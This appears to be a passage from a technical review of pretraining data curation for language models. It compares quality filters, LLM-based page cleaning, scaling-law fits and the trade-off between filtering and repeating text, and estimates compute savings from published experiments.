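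Penedo and colleagues then trained a model to grade pages as Llama did, but with much less compute. An existing network turned each page into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and a linear formula predicted the grade from those numbers. On 50,000 held-out test pages, the model's predictions matched Llama's grades well on which pages deserved at least a 3. The F1 score, which combines the share of selected pages that were correct and the share of good pages that were found, was 82%. Running the model over all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 hours, about a sixth of the time needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model once, at DCLM's training speed, on the 1.3 trillion tokens that passed. The team released those tokens as FineWeb-Edu.

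After 350 billion tokens, the 1.71-billion-parameter model scored 37% on MMLU when trained on FineWeb-Edu, compared with 33% when trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, it scored 57% compared with 46%. The average over all eight tests rose by about 2%. The gains on MMLU and ARC alone would raise the average by 1.9 points, so scores on the other six tests seem not to have improved on balance. This is unsurprising, because the classifier used to select FineWeb-Edu had instructions that described school knowledge.

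Penedo and colleagues also report that their model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, but needed about 300 billion tokens of Matrix, the next-best open corpus on that test, to match that score. At a fixed model size, this is a compute multiplier of nearly 8, though it may be inflated because it comes from the flat part of the MMLU curve just above chance.

Two classifiers with sensible definitions of quality can pick quite different text. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) ran the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers on the same snapshot and found that only 368 web domains appeared in both classifiers' top 1,000.

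More recent filters change how grades for a few documents are extended to billions. *TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) arranges all documents in a tree of clusters with similar content. A language model grades a random sample from a cluster. If nearly all of the sample is good, the program keeps the whole cluster, and if nearly all of it is bad, it discards the cluster. Otherwise it splits the cluster and repeats this on the parts. The number of grades needed depends on the number of clusters in the final division, not on the number of documents. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. At equal compute, the filtered text beat a random sample on their eight tests. It also beat FineWeb-Edu's method, but the researchers call that comparison inconclusive because a different language model supplied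 the grades.

All these filters depend on somebody's idea of a good document. DataRater (Calian and colleagues, 2025) is one of a family of methods that instead learn the value of text from its effect on training. An inner procedure trains a network on the text that the ratings favor, and an outer one gradually adjusts the ratings to reflect what helps the network. Busa-Fekete and colleagues consider that many such methods need too much compute to rate billions of documents.

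### From points to compute

Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, using about 140 and 280 billion tokens of each, which makes it easy to work out a compute multiplier. The two FineWeb-Edu runs show the gain from doubling compute. Dividing DCLM-Baseline's lead by that gain gives the number of doublings FineWeb-Edu would need to catch up, and the multiplier is 2 raised to that number.

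| Score | FineWeb-Edu, 140B | FineWeb-Edu, 280B | DCLM, 140B | DCLM, 280B | Multiplier at 140B | Multiplier at 280B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 38.7 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 48.9 | 3.2x | 4.6x |
| MMLU | 26.3 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 2.1x | 2.3x |
| All 53 tests | 22.1 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 31.8 | 2.3x | 8.2x |

Models trained on 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline beat those trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu on every measure. A multiplier of at least 2 therefore requires no assumption about the shape of the curve, although the margin is only 1 point on MMLU and half a point on the average of all tests. The larger multipliers do require one. The figure of 8.2 at 280 billion tokens assumes that scores with FineWeb-Edu would keep improving at the same rate up to 2.3 trillion tokens, which nobody tested.

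If each CORE score could be off by half a point, the 3.2x figure could be anywhere from 2.4x to 5.5x. The errors may be larger than that, because the paper reports MMLU scores of both 50.8 and 51.8 for DCLM-Baseline at the same nominal setting.

A larger discrepancy appears at 140 billion tokens, where the classifier experiments gave a CORE score of 41.0 instead of 44.1 with the same classifier and threshold. Those experiments used MinHash instead of the Bloom filter, but that made almost no difference elsewhere, so something else about the runs probably differed. Using 41.0 lowers the multiplier over FineWeb-Edu from 3.2 to 1.6.

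The saving should be larger over a weaker baseline than over FineWeb-Edu, which is already strictly filtered. RefinedWeb, which uses only rules and deduplication, scored 25.1 with 1.4 billion parameters and 36.9 with 6.9 billion. The larger run took about 24 times the compute, so the score rose 8.6 points per tenfold increase. If DCLM's score at the larger scale is 41.0, its advantage is 4.1 points and the compute multiplier is 3.0. If its score is 44.1, the advantage is 7.2 points and the multiplier is 6.9. The whole pipeline therefore probably saves several-fold in compute at this scale, but two or three runs are too few for a much more precise estimate.

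Li and colleagues also compared their models with released ones. Their final 7-billion-parameter model scored 63.7% on MMLU after 2.6 trillion tokens. MAP-Neo, previously the best model with open training data, scored 57.1% after 4.5 trillion tokens, which took about 70% more compute. Llama 3 8B, whose training data Meta didn't publish, scored 66.2% with 6.6 times the compute of the DCLM model. A shorter DCLM run of 280 billion tokens scored 5 points higher on MMLU than Llama 2 7B with a seventh of the compute. But it only roughly matched Llama 2 on CORE (48.9 against 49.2) and scored lower on the average of all 53 tests (31.8 against 34.1).

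None of these comparisons changes only the corpus, because the other developers used their own training recipes. The long DCLM run also included code and mathematics. Li and colleagues ended it with two separate phases on more strictly selected data with 30% mathematical text, then averaged the two resulting models into one. Overtraining also accounts for part of the factor of 6.6. By the Chinchilla formula, going from 2.6 to 15 trillion tokens lowers the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model by only 0.05. A model with 23 billion parameters would reach the same loss with 2.6 trillion tokens and half the compute that Llama 3 8B used. A compute-optimal run would therefore need much less than 6.6 times the compute to catch up.

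### Letting a language model clean the page

A long enough training run will exhaust a strictly filtered corpus. Li and colleagues deduplicated DCLM-Baseline piece by piece, and found that removing near-duplicates across the whole corpus would leave only about 1 trillion of its 3.8 trillion tokens. Their controlled runs needed at most 276 billion tokens, so the limited supply of text did not affect their results. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline for 15 trillion tokens, the length of Llama 3's training, would see the corpus about four times, and much of its text more often because of the near-duplicates.

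One way around the problem is to discard less. A classifier accepts or rejects a whole document, so a good explanation surrounded by advertisements may be lost. *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) replaces both the extraction program and the filters with a language model. The model receives a page's raw HTML and a written specification of useful training data, then turns the page into training text or discards it.

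From the same pool, this method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's, which combines several classifiers and adds rephrased text. If DCLM's method kept about 1.6% of the tokens, as it did in the original pool, this method's language model kept roughly a fifth. The larger corpus was also better, although keeping more text usually lowers its quality. Networks with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters had lower bits per byte when trained on it than on either of the other corpora, by up to 12.9%, on two sets of evaluations.

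Converting that into compute requires knowing how fast bits per byte on benchmark material falls as compute grows, which may be faster or slower than ordinary loss. If it followed the Chinchilla formula for a 2.9-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a 5% reduction would be equivalent to roughly 4 times the compute, and a 12.9% reduction to nearly 60 times. A 60-fold saving in general isn't plausible. More likely, the new text is especially useful for the material in the evaluations, or those scores improve with compute much faster than the formula assumes.

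Having a large model read every page on the web would take a great deal of compute, so Liang trained a cascade of three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier, a transformer with 26 million parameters and a version of the language model BERT with 68 million. The cascade makes the same decision as the large model about whether to keep a page 94.6% of the time. Surprisingly, its text was better for training than the large model's, and lowered the best bits per byte so far by a further 5.3 to 9.1% at 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters. The improvement must come from the 5.4% of decisions on which they differ or from the way the cascade extracts text.

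Other work also suggests that the cleaning model can be small. *ReScraper* (2026) trains a single 0.6-billion-parameter model on the outputs of three teacher models to do both extraction and cleaning. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting corpus scored a relative 3.8% higher than the strongest baseline, or about two points on a score of 50.

Liang used the cascade to build Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens. It is 4.5 times the size of DCLM-Baseline and large enough for a training run as long as Llama 3's without repeating data.

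## How the saving changes with the size of the run

Training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model took about 3,300 times as much compute as the largest standard run in *DataComp-LM*. A saving measured in the smaller run might shrink or vanish in the larger one. To test this, researchers fit scaling laws to dozens of runs on each corpus and compare the curves.

### Choosing text that resembles the tests

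Apple's *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* trained over 500 models on 11 corpora this way and compared the curves between 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOPs. Its filter, BETR (benchmark-targeted ranking), selects text directly for its similarity to the benchmarks. For the DCLM classifier, Li and colleagues had instead found good examples by trial and error, checking each candidate against benchmarks.

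The researchers compute embeddings of over 14,000 benchmark examples and a sample of 10 million documents. They rank all the documents by similarity to each example. A document's score is its best rank for any example, so a page that closely matches one question scores higher than one that vaguely matches hundreds. To reach the top tenth, a document has to be among the 200 or so closest to some example. The researchers then train a fastText classifier to recognize the top tenth, use it to score the rest of the pool, and keep the top 10% of tokens.

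The examples come from the benchmarks' training questions. Using the test questions instead raised the average score by only 0.1 points, so leaked answers don't explain the results. Rewarding average similarity instead of the best rank lowered the score from 62.2 to 58.2.

The researchers measured accuracy on ten "core" tests, including MMLU, and filtered two pools. One is web text cleaned with the RefinedWeb rules. The other is Nemotron-CC, in which about 30% of the tokens are rephrased text. These are the compute multipliers over each unfiltered pool:

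| Filter | RefinedWeb pool | Nemotron-CC pool |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM's classifier | 2.6x | 1.9x |
| BETR aimed at the 10 core tests | 4.7x | 4.7x |
| BETR aimed at 39 other tests | 3.1x | 3.0x |

When BETR is aimed at the core tests, its multiplier over DCLM's classifier is therefore 1.8 on the first pool and 2.5 on the second. Li and colleagues' scores gave a multiplier over RefinedWeb of either 3.0 or 6.9. The 2.6 for DCLM's classifier from the fitted curves suggests that the lower figure is closer, although the tests differ.

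These averages combine tests with very different savings. On Nemotron-CC, BETR's multiplier over no filtering is 10.4 on ARC-Easy (school science), 5.2 on MMLU and only 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that selection works best when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents. General language skill can be learned from nearly all text, so selecting documents helps less with it.

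PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about everyday objects, doesn't fit neatly into either group. Its multiplier on Nemotron-CC is 9.5 when BETR targets the core tests, which include PIQA, and 0.4 when BETR targets the 39 others. In the second case, a model trained on the filtered text needs 2.5 times as much compute to reach the same score as one trained on the unfiltered pool.

Targeting the core tests helped less on other tests. The researchers trained models with 6.7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens of each corpus from the RefinedWeb pool and gave them the 39 other tests. The model trained on core-targeted text came third with an average of 44.2, behind BETR aimed at those 39 tests (46.4) and DCLM's classifier (46.3), and level with no filtering. So on this pool, a filter with a multiplier of 4.7 on its own ten tests saved no compute on the other 39. On Nemotron-CC it came third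 again, with 48.5, but beat the unfiltered pool's 45.0.

The reverse experiment is a better guide to the general saving. In it, BETR targets the 39 tests and the researchers score the models on the ten core ones. Dividing the multipliers in the table gives BETR a compute multiplier of 1.2 over DCLM's classifier on the first pool and 1.6 on the second.

### Training the same model for longer

Averaging the multiplier over a whole curve, as these figures do, hides any change along it. The 6.7-billion-parameter models help here, because the researchers trained them on both 140 billion and 1.4 trillion tokens. Average scores on the core tests for the RefinedWeb pool were:

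| Filter | 140 billion tokens | 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 63.3 |
| DCLM's classifier | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| BETR aimed at the core tests | 62.3 | 66.5 |

The advantage of filtering with DCLM's classifier over not filtering fell from 5.0 points to 1.5. Ten repeated runs on one corpus had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, so the drop is too large to be due to chance.

The leads convert into multipliers if we assume that each score rises linearly with the logarithm of the token count. Text chosen by DCLM's classifier reached 61.0 after 140 billion tokens, and the unfiltered pool would need about 670 billion, a multiplier of 4.8. At the upper end, DCLM's text would reach 63.3 after about 560 billion tokens, and the unfiltered pool needed 1.4 trillion, so the multiplier is 2.5. For BETR, the same calculation gives 7.3 at the lower end and 5.8 at the upper end. Real curves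 flatten as they rise, which would bring the two multipliers for each method closer together.

MMLU accounts for part of this, because the unfiltered model was still near chance on it after 140 billion tokens. But the multiplier of DCLM's classifier still falls without MMLU, from 3.5 to 1.8, and on Nemotron-CC (with MMLU) it falls from 3.2 to 1.9. BETR's multiplier over DCLM's classifier, however, is 2.2 at the lower end and 2.5 at the upper. So the saving from filtering at all seems to shrink with longer training, while the advantage of one strict filter over another does not, at least on the tests that the better filter targets.

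### Looser filters for larger runs

One reason for the shrinking lead could be that a filter strict enough for a small run is too strict for a large one. The Apple researchers tested this on Nemotron-CC by keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of tokens by BETR score. Keeping 3% gave the best compute-optimal models below 10²¹ FLOPs, and keeping 10% was best around 10²². The fitted curves put 30% ahead beyond 10²³. The researchers summarized this in a power law for F, the best percentage to keep:

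$$F = 4\times10^{-5}\,C^{0.25}$$

Every tenfold increase in compute raises the best filtering rate by a factor of 1.8. On the RefinedWeb pool, the fitted rate is F = 6 × 10⁻³ × C^0.14, where C is compute, so the factor is only 1.4.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Keep, Nemotron-CC | Keep, RefinedWeb pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 4% | 4% |
| 10²¹ | 7% | 5% |
| 10²² | 13% | 7% |
| 10²³ | 22% | 10% |

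The paper's summary gives 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 30% at 10²³, but those are the best-performing of the four settings tested, and the formula gives 4% and 22%. The last row is a forecast, since the largest runs used to fit the formula took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Extrapolating much further is unreliable, because the formula reaches 100%, which means no filtering, near 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs on one pool and near 10³⁰ on the other. The researchers chose a power law for its simplicity and note that another curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%.

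The law also assumes an unlimited supply of text. Keeping the top 10% of Nemotron-CC leaves 630 billion tokens, so a developer who needs 15 trillion would have to loosen the filter or repeat text.

For overtrained models the best filter loosens more slowly. With the model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters, the best share grew only as D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens, and keeping 30% never became the best choice below 10²⁴ FLOPs. In compute-optimal training, model size N and tokens D both grow roughly as the square root of compute. If one formula covers both cases, it has to be close to

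$$F \propto N^{0.37}\,D^{0.13}$$

By this estimate, the share of the pool a network should train on rises by a factor of 2.3 if the network is ten times larger, but only 1.3 if training is ten times longer. Model size matters more, as Mohri and colleagues' matrix model would suggest, because a larger network in that model has room for both junk and useful text. A small model trained for a very long time should still get strictly filtered text, if there is enough of it.

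### Curves with different slopes and floors

The exchange rate between good and ordinary tokens is based on the assumption that better data changes only the effective number of tokens. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues tested this in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), using QualityPajama, a set of 23 corpora made from about 3 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. Fourteen of the corpora came from filters. Some filters removed offensive pages, badly formatted pages or duplicates, and others sorted pages by sentence length or by PageRank, a score based on links from other pages. For most of the other corpora, a language model rephrased some or all of the text. The researchers trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and measured their loss on fixed texts, mostly from The Pile.

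Ardalani and colleagues fitted the five constants of the Chinchilla formula to each corpus, and all five differed between corpora. The changes often offset each other. When a filter made loss fall faster with model size (a higher α), it usually also raised the coefficient A, which increases loss. The fitted curves therefore crossed often, and the best corpus for a small budget was frequently not the best for a large one. The best share of rephrased text also changed with compute. Ardalani and colleagues advise developers to compare whole curves rather than trust a small experiment.

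But imprecise fitting can produce the same pattern. The runs cover a limited range of model sizes, so a fit that overestimates α must also overestimate A to pass through the same points. At a billion parameters, raising α by 0.1 and A eightfold leaves the prediction unchanged. Across the filtered corpora, the rank correlation is 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β, as such errors would produce. Ardalani and colleagues checked for this with a more stable fitting method and still found consistent differences between corpora, so some of the shifts are probably real.

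The batch size is a further problem. Every run used batches of 1 million tokens, so a run of 100 million tokens adjusted the parameters only about 100 times. The Apple team used a published formula for the largest batch that does no harm, B* = 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, which gives about 130,000 tokens for a run this short. By that formula, QualityPajama's batches were too large in every run shorter than about 7 billion tokens. Those runs would have ended with a higher loss than smaller batches would have given on the same text, which distorts the fitted effect of training tokens.

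### The claimed savings from deduplication

The largest compute multipliers for a simple cleaning step come from these fits. Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text and reduced the compute needed by a factor of 100. Removing near-duplicates as well, down to a similarity of 0.7, reduced it by a factor of 300 compared with no deduplication and by a factor of 10 compared with exact deduplication. These figures don't agree, because 100 times 10 is 1,000, not 300, so they could all be correct only if they come from different points on the curves.

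The plotted curves run to 10³⁵ FLOPs. The largest run on filtered text had 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, so the plot extends nearly 14 orders of magnitude beyond the data. To see what the multiplier would be at realistic budgets, one can use the published constants directly. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) derives how compute-optimal loss falls in a law of this form:

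$$L(C) - E \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

For the corpus with duplicates, α is 0.39 and β is 0.171, so γ is 0.119. For the corpus without exact duplicates they are 0.34 and 0.156, so γ is 0.107. Loss above the floor therefore falls more *slowly* on the deduplicated text, and on that basis its advantage should shrink with scale. It grows in the published curves only because the fitted floor E is 0.05 with deduplication and 0.50 without. The table shows the multiplier with these floors, and with a single floor for both corpora while the other constants stay the same:

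| Compute used on deduplicated text (FLOPs) | Multiplier, fitted floors | Multiplier, equal floors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10²¹ (largest run on filtered text) | about 13x | about 5x |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1 405B) | about 35x | about 2x |
| 10²⁷ | about 120x | about 1.4x |

The hundredfold saving appears only at several hundred thousand times the compute of the largest run, and it depends entirely on the difference in floors. The floor is also the least reliable constant. Ardalani and colleagues report that 59% of their standard fits put it below 0.1, which they regard as a failure because real text is never that predictable. The floor for deduplicated text, 0.05, is below that threshold. The last column sets the floors equal without refitting the other constants, so it isn't a proper estimate, but it shows how much of the claimed saving comes from the difference in floors.

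Even the 13x at the top of the table looks doubtful. The constants fitted to text without deduplication imply that the compute-optimal run at that budget would use 1.2 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the longest run on filtered text. They also imply that the 8-billion-parameter model would have a loss of 7.7 after 40 billion tokens, which means it would typically give the correct token a probability of 1 in 2,300. The Chinchilla constants, fitted to different text, give a loss of 2.3 for a run of that size. Deduplication may well save compute, but we can't tell how much from these fits.

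### How often small runs pick the right corpus

Small training runs can often show which of two corpora will be better for a larger model, although they should be poor guides if curves cross as often as Ardalani and colleagues found. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 corpora, with three random seeds and 100 tokens per parameter. For every pair of corpora, they checked whether the one that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters, on the average of ten multiple-choice tests. Results at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and each run used roughly a fortieth of the compute of a 1-billion-parameter run.

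A ranking from one small size can't be used to predict which pairs of datasets will change places at a larger size. The 80% accuracy therefore suggests that no more than about a fifth of pairs truly change places over this range, and chance variation must account for some of the errors. Scores from repeated runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model had standard deviations of up to 2 points. Magnusson and colleagues often saw fitted trends cross, but found it hard to tell real crossings from noise.

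They also tried the remedy that Ardalani and colleagues recommend. For each corpus, they fitted a scaling law to results from models of several small sizes and extrapolated it to 1 billion parameters, then picked the predicted winner. None of the eight ways they tried of doing this gave better decisions than ranking the corpora at one small size with the same compute. An extrapolated curve can in principle predict that one corpus will overtake another as models grow, but in these tests the fitting error evidently cancelled out that benefit.

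Scoring small models by the probability of the correct answer instead of by accuracy helped more. With this measure, proxy runs with 0.01% of the target's compute identified the better corpus over 80% of the time on several tests, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval.

Some crossings may come from the training settings rather than the text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained a 125-million-parameter model on DCLM's corpus and on a more strictly deduplicated version of it. DCLM's corpus gave better results at one common learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, but the deduplicated version did better at a slightly higher rate. Researchers usually give every corpus the same settings, so the choice of settings can determine which corpus does better. Ardalani and colleagues used one peak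 learning rate for all their corpora and model sizes.

For a single training step, an approximation shows why the learning rate η matters. The change in test loss is

$$\Delta \ell_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla \ell_{\text{test}}\cdot\nabla \ell_{\text{train}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell_{\text{train}}^{\top} H\,\nabla \ell_{\text{train}}$$

The first term measures how far changing the model's weights to better predict the training text also improves its predictions of the test text. The second depends on H, the curvature of the test loss, and grows with the square of the learning rate. At ordinary learning rates, it can outweigh a real difference in the first term. Wang and colleagues therefore trained their proxy models at a learning rate at most a thirtieth of the usual one. The resulting rankings of 23 corpora correlated above 0.95 with the rankings from 1-billion-parameter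 models whose settings were tuned separately for each corpus.

Within the range of run sizes tested this way so far, the ranking of corpora is fairly stable, and good proxy runs can find it. But the largest run in *DataDecide* used 7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and Llama 3.1 405B used more than 50,000 times that. The saving can also change when the ranking doesn't. In the Apple runs, the multiplier of DCLM's classifier roughly halved while its text stayed ahead.

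### Whether better data calls for larger models

Under the exchange rate, a developer who switches to a better corpus should also train a larger model on fewer tokens. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek LLM found a shift in this direction in 2024. *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (Pandey, 2024) reports that cleaner data raised the exponent with which the best model size grows with compute, and that the developers suggested high-quality text is more logical and becomes easier to predict after enough training. According to *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), they used eight compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and in their published fit model size grows as C^0.524 and tokens as C^0.476, where C is compute. Under this fit, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls by nearly 30% when compute increases a thousandfold.

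Pandey's own experiments used artificial languages generated from random grammars. As the text became harder to compress, the best split of compute shifted from larger models toward more tokens. This agrees with DeepSeek's explanation if cleaner text is also more predictable. But the models trained on at most 100 million tokens, and four of the five fitted values for the lowest possible loss were negative, one of them −1,693, although a loss cannot be negative. The fitted constants are therefore of little use, though the direction of the shift may be right.

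The other two sets of fits disagree with DeepSeek's result and with each other. In the Apple experiments, the best ratio was around 10 to 12 tokens per parameter for every filter, with no clear trend as compute grew. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the exchange rate predicts a shift only when the test text stays fixed, and the researchers found each optimum from the loss on held-out text from the training corpus. Ardalani and colleagues used fixed test texts and found that filtering shifted the optimum toward more tokens. Removing offensive pages lowered the exponent for the best model size from 0.477 to 0.299. In their fits, at the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, the best ratio of tokens to parameters was up to 182 times higher for one corpus than for another.

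How much this affects compute depends on which result is right. By the Chinchilla constants, a run whose ratio of tokens to parameters is off by a factor of 4 needs only about 16% more compute to reach the same loss, so shifts as small as those in DeepSeek's or Apple's results would barely affect a compute multiplier. A run whose ratio is off by a factor of 182 would need six or seven times as much compute, which is more than most filters save.

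## Filtering and repeating against keeping more text

When a training run needs more text than a strictly filtered corpus contains, the developer has to repeat the good text or add worse text. Either choice offsets some of the reduction in compute from filtering. Which is better depends on how much the model still learns from repeated text.

### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of repeating text in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, using more than 400 training runs on samples of C4, an older corpus of cleaned web text. The models had 10 million to 8.7 billion parameters and were trained for up to 1,500 passes over their text. Repeating text a few times worked almost as well as using new text. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens had a validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same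 model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

To fit a formula, they assumed that each further pass over the corpus loses a fixed proportion of its value. If the corpus has U distinct tokens and the model makes E passes over it, the number of effective tokens is

$$D' = U\left[1 + R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R^{*}}\right)\right]$$

The constant R*, fitted at about 15, sets how slowly repeated text loses its value. At that setting, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes over a corpus are worth the same as one pass over fresh text 3.7 times its size, and for ten passes the figure is 7.8 times. The total never exceeds 16 times the size of the corpus, however long training continues.

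D' replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. A matching formula discounts parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for U tokens. In Muennighoff and colleagues' fit, extra parameters lose their value faster than repeated tokens do, so a developer who is short of text should use most of any extra compute for more passes instead of a larger model. They tested this with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and a model with 27% fewer parameters than under the Chinchilla split reached a lower loss than the model that followed the split. Better text has the opposite effect on model size under the exchange rate, favoring larger models.

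### How much better the kept text has to be

Suppose a developer has a pool of P tokens and enough compute to process P tokens. Using the whole pool once gives P effective tokens. Keeping the best 10% and making ten passes over it gives 0.1P × 7.8 = 0.78P effective tokens before counting quality. The two options break even when each kept token is worth 1/0.78 ≈ 1.28 average tokens from the pool, so the kept text only has to be about 28% better than average.

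With more compute, the developer can repeat the whole pool too, and the comparison changes:

| Passes over the whole pool | Passes over the best 10% | Effective tokens, whole pool | Effective tokens, best 10% (before quality) | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10P | 0.10P | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00P | 0.78P | 1.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.97P | 1.18P | 1.7 |
| 4 | 40 | 3.72P | 1.49P | 2.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 7.77P | 1.60P | 4.9 |

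With unlimited compute, the kept text would have to be ten times better, because a model can learn ten times as much from the whole pool before repeating it stops helping.

Measured multipliers give a rough idea of where real filters fall in this table. DCLM's classifier keeps about a tenth of the RefinedWeb pool. Its multiplier was 2.6 on average, and 1.8 at the upper end of the longer runs when MMLU is excluded. If q for its text equals these multipliers, filtering is better until training makes between two and a bit over four passes over the pool. The pool has 24 trillion tokens, so the break-even run would process roughly 55 to 100 trillion. Near-duplicates would lower that figure, because the filtered corpus has only about 1 trillion distinct tokens.

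This calculation assumes that good and ordinary text lose value at the same rate, and that a good token is worth the same multiple of an ordinary one throughout training.

### The first evidence, from images

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to argue that developers can't choose a filter without knowing how much compute they will use. The team trained models that match images with captions, using a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter called LAION kept the 10% of pairs in which the caption best fitted the image. After 128 million training samples, models trained on the filtered pairs were on average 7.5 points more accurate across 18 tests than models trained on the whole pool. This lead then shrank, and beyond about 450 million samples the unfiltered pool gave better results. That many samples amounts to about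 35 passes over the filtered pairs, or 3.5 over the whole pool.

Goyal and colleagues found that effective samples alone couldn't describe mixtures of good and bad data. In their law, error falls as a power of the number of samples, and the exponent itself weakens with each pass:

$$b_k = b \cdot 2^{-(k-1)/\tau}$$

Here b is the exponent on the first pass, k is the pass number, and τ is the number of passes it takes for the exponent to halve. The best tenth of the pool had an exponent of −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had −0.10. After four passes, the best tenth was improving the model more slowly than fresh data from the fourth-best tenth would have. The law predicted that ImageNet accuracy would be highest when keeping the top 10% for runs of up to 100 million samples, the top 20% for up to 350 million and the top 30% for longer runs.

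The switch from filtering to keeping more data may come at a different point for language models. Image-caption training compares each image with other captions as well as its own, so the number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the pool's size. Goyal and colleagues note that a pool ten times larger might allow many more passes before filtering stops helping.

### Repeating filtered text in language models

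*Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same comparison as the worked example. At several compute budgets, it compares models trained on ten passes over a sample of DCLM-Baseline with models trained on one pass over a RefinedWeb sample ten times as large. The models trained on the repeated text did better, as expected from the low break-even point of 1.3.

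Winning required a change to the training recipe. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes it harder for a network to memorize individual documents. Fang and colleagues increased it for runs with more repetition. The table gives CORE scores for a model with 12.6 billion parameters, trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline in total:

| Passes over the text | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
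|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

With the normal weight decay, a model trained for ten passes scored 6.1 points below one trained on fresh text of the same quality. Doubling the weight decay reduced the gap to 2.7 points. Muennighoff and colleagues used one standard recipe, so their formula may understate how useful repeated text is with better settings. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay with roughly the square root of the number of passes. That would mean tripling it for ten passes, but doubling worked better here.

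Models with more training tokens per parameter also tolerated more repetition, which fits the earlier advice to train smaller models when text is scarce. When the researchers measured loss on C4, repetition reduced the value of C4, RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline at similar rates despite their differences in quality, as the break-even calculation assumes. The researchers expect the result to reverse when text is much scarcer than compute, so that a few passes over RefinedWeb would be better than dozens of passes over DCLM-Baseline.

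Scarcity is already a practical problem in languages other than English. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) scored 496 million German web pages for coherence, information and educational value. They kept the 5% that met all three criteria, about 28 billion tokens. A model with 350 million parameters trained for 3.6 passes over this text scored 39.2 on average over six tests. The same model scored 34.4 after one pass over 100 billion tokens of random pages. At 1 billion parameters, the gap was 5.1 points. Training the larger model for 7.2 passes over the filtered text added another 2.1 points, so it was still learning from the repeated text.

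By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, this is a fairly easy test for filtering, because the German core had to be only 6% better than random pages to break even at 3.6 passes, and 18% better at 7.2. The filtered run also had a small unrelated advantage because each corpus had its own tokenizer. The core's tokenizer used about 11% fewer tokens per word on its own text, so the model read more text in the same 100 billion tokens.

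Repetition doesn't make up for a poor filter. Aynetdinov and colleagues also tested a 21-billion-token German corpus that another team had selected with weaker classifiers. A model trained on it for 4.8 passes scored 33.1, below the score for random pages. A model trained on 50 billion random tokens and then 50 billion from the core scored 37.6, which didn't beat training on the core alone.

### When repetition does harm

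In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the value of repeating a token can fall to zero but not below it. In some of their runs, however, including those with 44 passes over the data, loss began to rise partway through training. Repeating only a small part of the training text can also harm a model.

Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on a deduplicated version of FineWeb-Edu. Fresh text always made up 90% of the training tokens. The other 10% came from a set of documents that the model saw R times each, so raising R made the set smaller.

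The damage was greatest at intermediate values of R. For the 344-million-parameter model, the worst case was repeating 4.5 million tokens about 155 times. The model then reached the same loss as one trained without repetition on 67% of the compute. Repetition therefore wasted 33% of the compute, roughly three times the 10% or so that would have been wasted if the repeated tokens had taught the model nothing.

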